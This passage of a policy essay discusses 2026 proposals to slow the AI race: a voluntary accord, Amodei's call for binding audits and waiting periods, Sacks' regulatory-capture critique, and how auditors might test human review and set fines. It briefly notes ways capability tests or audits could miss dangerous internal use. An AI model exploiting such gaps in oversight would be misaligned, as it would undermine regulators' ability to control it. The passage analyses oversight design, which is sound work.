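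In September, the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws urged AI companies to coordinate without waiting for Washington. They wrote that coordinated efforts to set the pace are probably "the only mechanisms capable" of preventing a catastrophe (New York State Assembly, 2026). Eight days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI companies endorsed one within nine hours. The four companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House at the end of the month, but *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) found no new laws and "no real enforcement" by the beginning of December.

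Like the anti-doping charter that Eber suggested, the accord costs nothing to sign, even for a company that plans to race ahead.

On 30 November, Amodei proposed binding rules. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) accepts that commercial competition creates a race to the bottom, but thinks companies can partly counteract it with a "Race to the Top". He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. He says those companies then become much more interested in those practices. If so, talented staff reward careful companies somewhat as cycling teams rewarded riders with normal blood profiles. This is his account of his own company, and he evidently thinks the effect is too weak, since he also wants a law.

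Parekh (2026) explains how the law would work in his newsletter, *AI: Reset to Zero*. Companies would have to assess the risks of each of their most advanced models when they start training it, when they start using it internally, and when they sell it. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and evaluators would work inside the companies, much as bank supervisors work inside banks. The government could block a release or even a training run. Amodei would also make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, which would directly limit how quickly they can delegate research to AI.

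Anthropic has adopted its own waiting period, but it lasts only 14 days. Parekh adds that the company is delaying the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. The gap between 14 days and 60 to 90 is what we would expect in a prisoner's dilemma from a company that wants more restraint but doesn't want to be the only one showing it, though Anthropic may just be trying the idea out. A company gives up more by delaying than by signing, so a delay is better evidence that it means what it says. OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models in September, according to Parekh. Its leaders also want shared limits on AI's capabilities, but their proposal doesn't mention a role for government or enforcement.

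David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that protects the companies it claims to restrain. He argues that big companies can absorb the fixed costs of complying and that the plan "does not work at all" for the many small custom models that businesses use. He is right that fixed costs are easier for big companies to absorb, since a $5 million audit would take 0.05% of the revenue of a $10 billion company but half the revenue of a $10 million one.

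A law could exempt small models, and Amodei's proposals focus on the most advanced ones. But VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about smaller models, especially those that anyone can download and alter. Testing every company's models may drive out small companies, but testing only those of the leading companies would leave some of the danger unaddressed. Sports organizations face a milder version of this choice when they concentrate testing on elite athletes.

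Amodei has a stake in rules that burden his rivals, which is a good reason for somebody else to write them but doesn't show that the danger is invented. VandeHei and Allen cite reporting that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic think their companies' most powerful internal models are no longer safe to release, and that some want to stop training new ones. A company that only wanted to shut out small competitors would not need to delay its own next model.

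A national law also can't bind every competitor. Amodei opposes stopping AI development, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He also wants the United States to seek cooperation with China on safety. Without such an agreement, American companies could be like an athlete who faces strict tests while a rival's government hides the rival's positive tests.

### Whether the race is as fast as it looks

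Experts disagree much more about the dangers of AI than about those of steroids. Steroid users may play down the harm, but few people seriously argue that an unlimited dose is safe. Kulveit and colleagues think delegating to AI could end in human extinction, while Amodei thinks the risks can be very small with the right choices. Sacks says the fears are "becoming a panic" in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. Companies therefore don't all have full knowledge in the sense used for athletes, because they don't agree that everyone would be better off if nobody delegated. A company that expects only benefits has no reason to want a rule, even if it trusts its rivals to obey.

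Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to improve quickly and transform society, but they argue that how fast people and organizations change will limit its effects more than the technology will. For example, AI may find new drugs faster, but clinical trials still take years. In April 2025, two of them set out a stronger version of this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They predicted that the largest economic effects would take decades, that people and organizations would stay in control, and that controlling AI would become a growing part of people's jobs.

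If they are right, a company gains less by delegating before its rivals do, because it can't change its procedures and staff fast enough to use everything the AI can do. In the earlier example, suppose delegating raises a company's chance of taking the market from a cautious rival from 50 percent to 60 percent, instead of to 100, and lowers the rival's chance to 40. The competitive gain is then 10. Adding savings of 10 brings the total benefit to 20, which is less than the expected cost of 30 from AI failures, so both companies keep people in charge without any rule.

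Slow change gives society time, but it doesn't remove the competitive pressure. If some organizations adapt faster than others, they can compete on speed, and the easiest way to adapt faster may be to drop human checks. AI development also faces fewer of these obstacles than medicine, since an AI company can use a new model on its own code without waiting for a clinical trial. Kapoor and colleagues treat AI's ability to automate AI research as an open question. They see a growing gap between AI's performance on open-ended tasks and on tasks whose results are easy to check, where it has advanced rapidly. In their first tests of open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the papers written by leading AI systems. The team plans to repeat the tests with better models.

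They also call resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm from AI, the most neglected defence. Resilience matters more for delegation than for doping because the harm can fall on outsiders. A hospital that can keep working when its AI fails protects its patients even if the AI company broke the rules. But a company that expects society to cope with its failures may take more risks.

### What an audit would have to measure

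Drug testers start with a list of prohibited substances, but there is no equivalent list for decisions delegated to AI. Software has long made small decisions, such as those about product recommendations and deliveries, so a regulator would first have to say which decisions matter, such as dismissing staff, refusing medical treatment or changing a safety system. It could then ask each organization what share of these decisions its AI makes without a person's approval.

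Approval can also be a formality. A manager who approves 500 AI decisions in an eight-hour day averages less than a minute on each. An auditor could measure how closely people check by secretly inserting mistakes and counting how many they catch. Suppose careful reviewers catch 80 percent of the mistakes and careless ones catch 20 percent. If the auditor inserts ten and sets a pass mark of five, careful reviewers will fail less than 1 percent of the time, and careless ones will pass about 3 percent of the time.

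The planted mistakes would have to resemble the AI's real ones, which may be hard if it makes mistakes that people don't recognize. Unlike baseball's first drug tests, the audit would also have to be unannounced, because a company with advance notice could tell its staff to take more care that week.

An evaluator with access to a company's records could easily check a required waiting period before a new model works on the next one, because it depends on two dates. Thresholds for how capable a model may become are much harder to check, because they need tests that measure the relevant abilities. If most tests cover tasks with easily checked answers, as Kapoor and colleagues say, a model could stay below the threshold while being dangerous in some other way, or exceed it while being harmless. Amodei still prefers such thresholds to a limit on computing power, because they reward companies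 for making models safer. A limit on computing power might be easier to enforce, but it would restrict careful and careless companies equally.

Evaluators also need to see what a company does internally. An AI company could keep its products within the rules while delegating far more of its own research to AI, much as an athlete can dope in training and pass a test on race day. Someone outside the company also has to choose the evaluators and protect them if they find something embarrassing, since cycling's federation had strong incentives not to expose Armstrong.

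Even accurate audits won't deter anyone if the penalty is too small. In the example where delegation saves 10 and AI failures cost 30, a company that breaks the rules by delegating comes out 30 ahead, so the expected penalty has to be more than 30. If audits catch one violation in five, the fine has to exceed 150, which is more than the whole market is worth. If they catch three in five, a fine of just over 50 is enough. The required fine also rises as AI becomes more useful. With savings of 40, it has to exceed 300 if audits catch one violation in five and 100 if they catch three. Few regulators could impose fines that large, so they would need either a very high chance of detection or the power to take away the prize by stopping a company from using the system. The need for high detection is a good argument for keeping evaluators inside companies all year.
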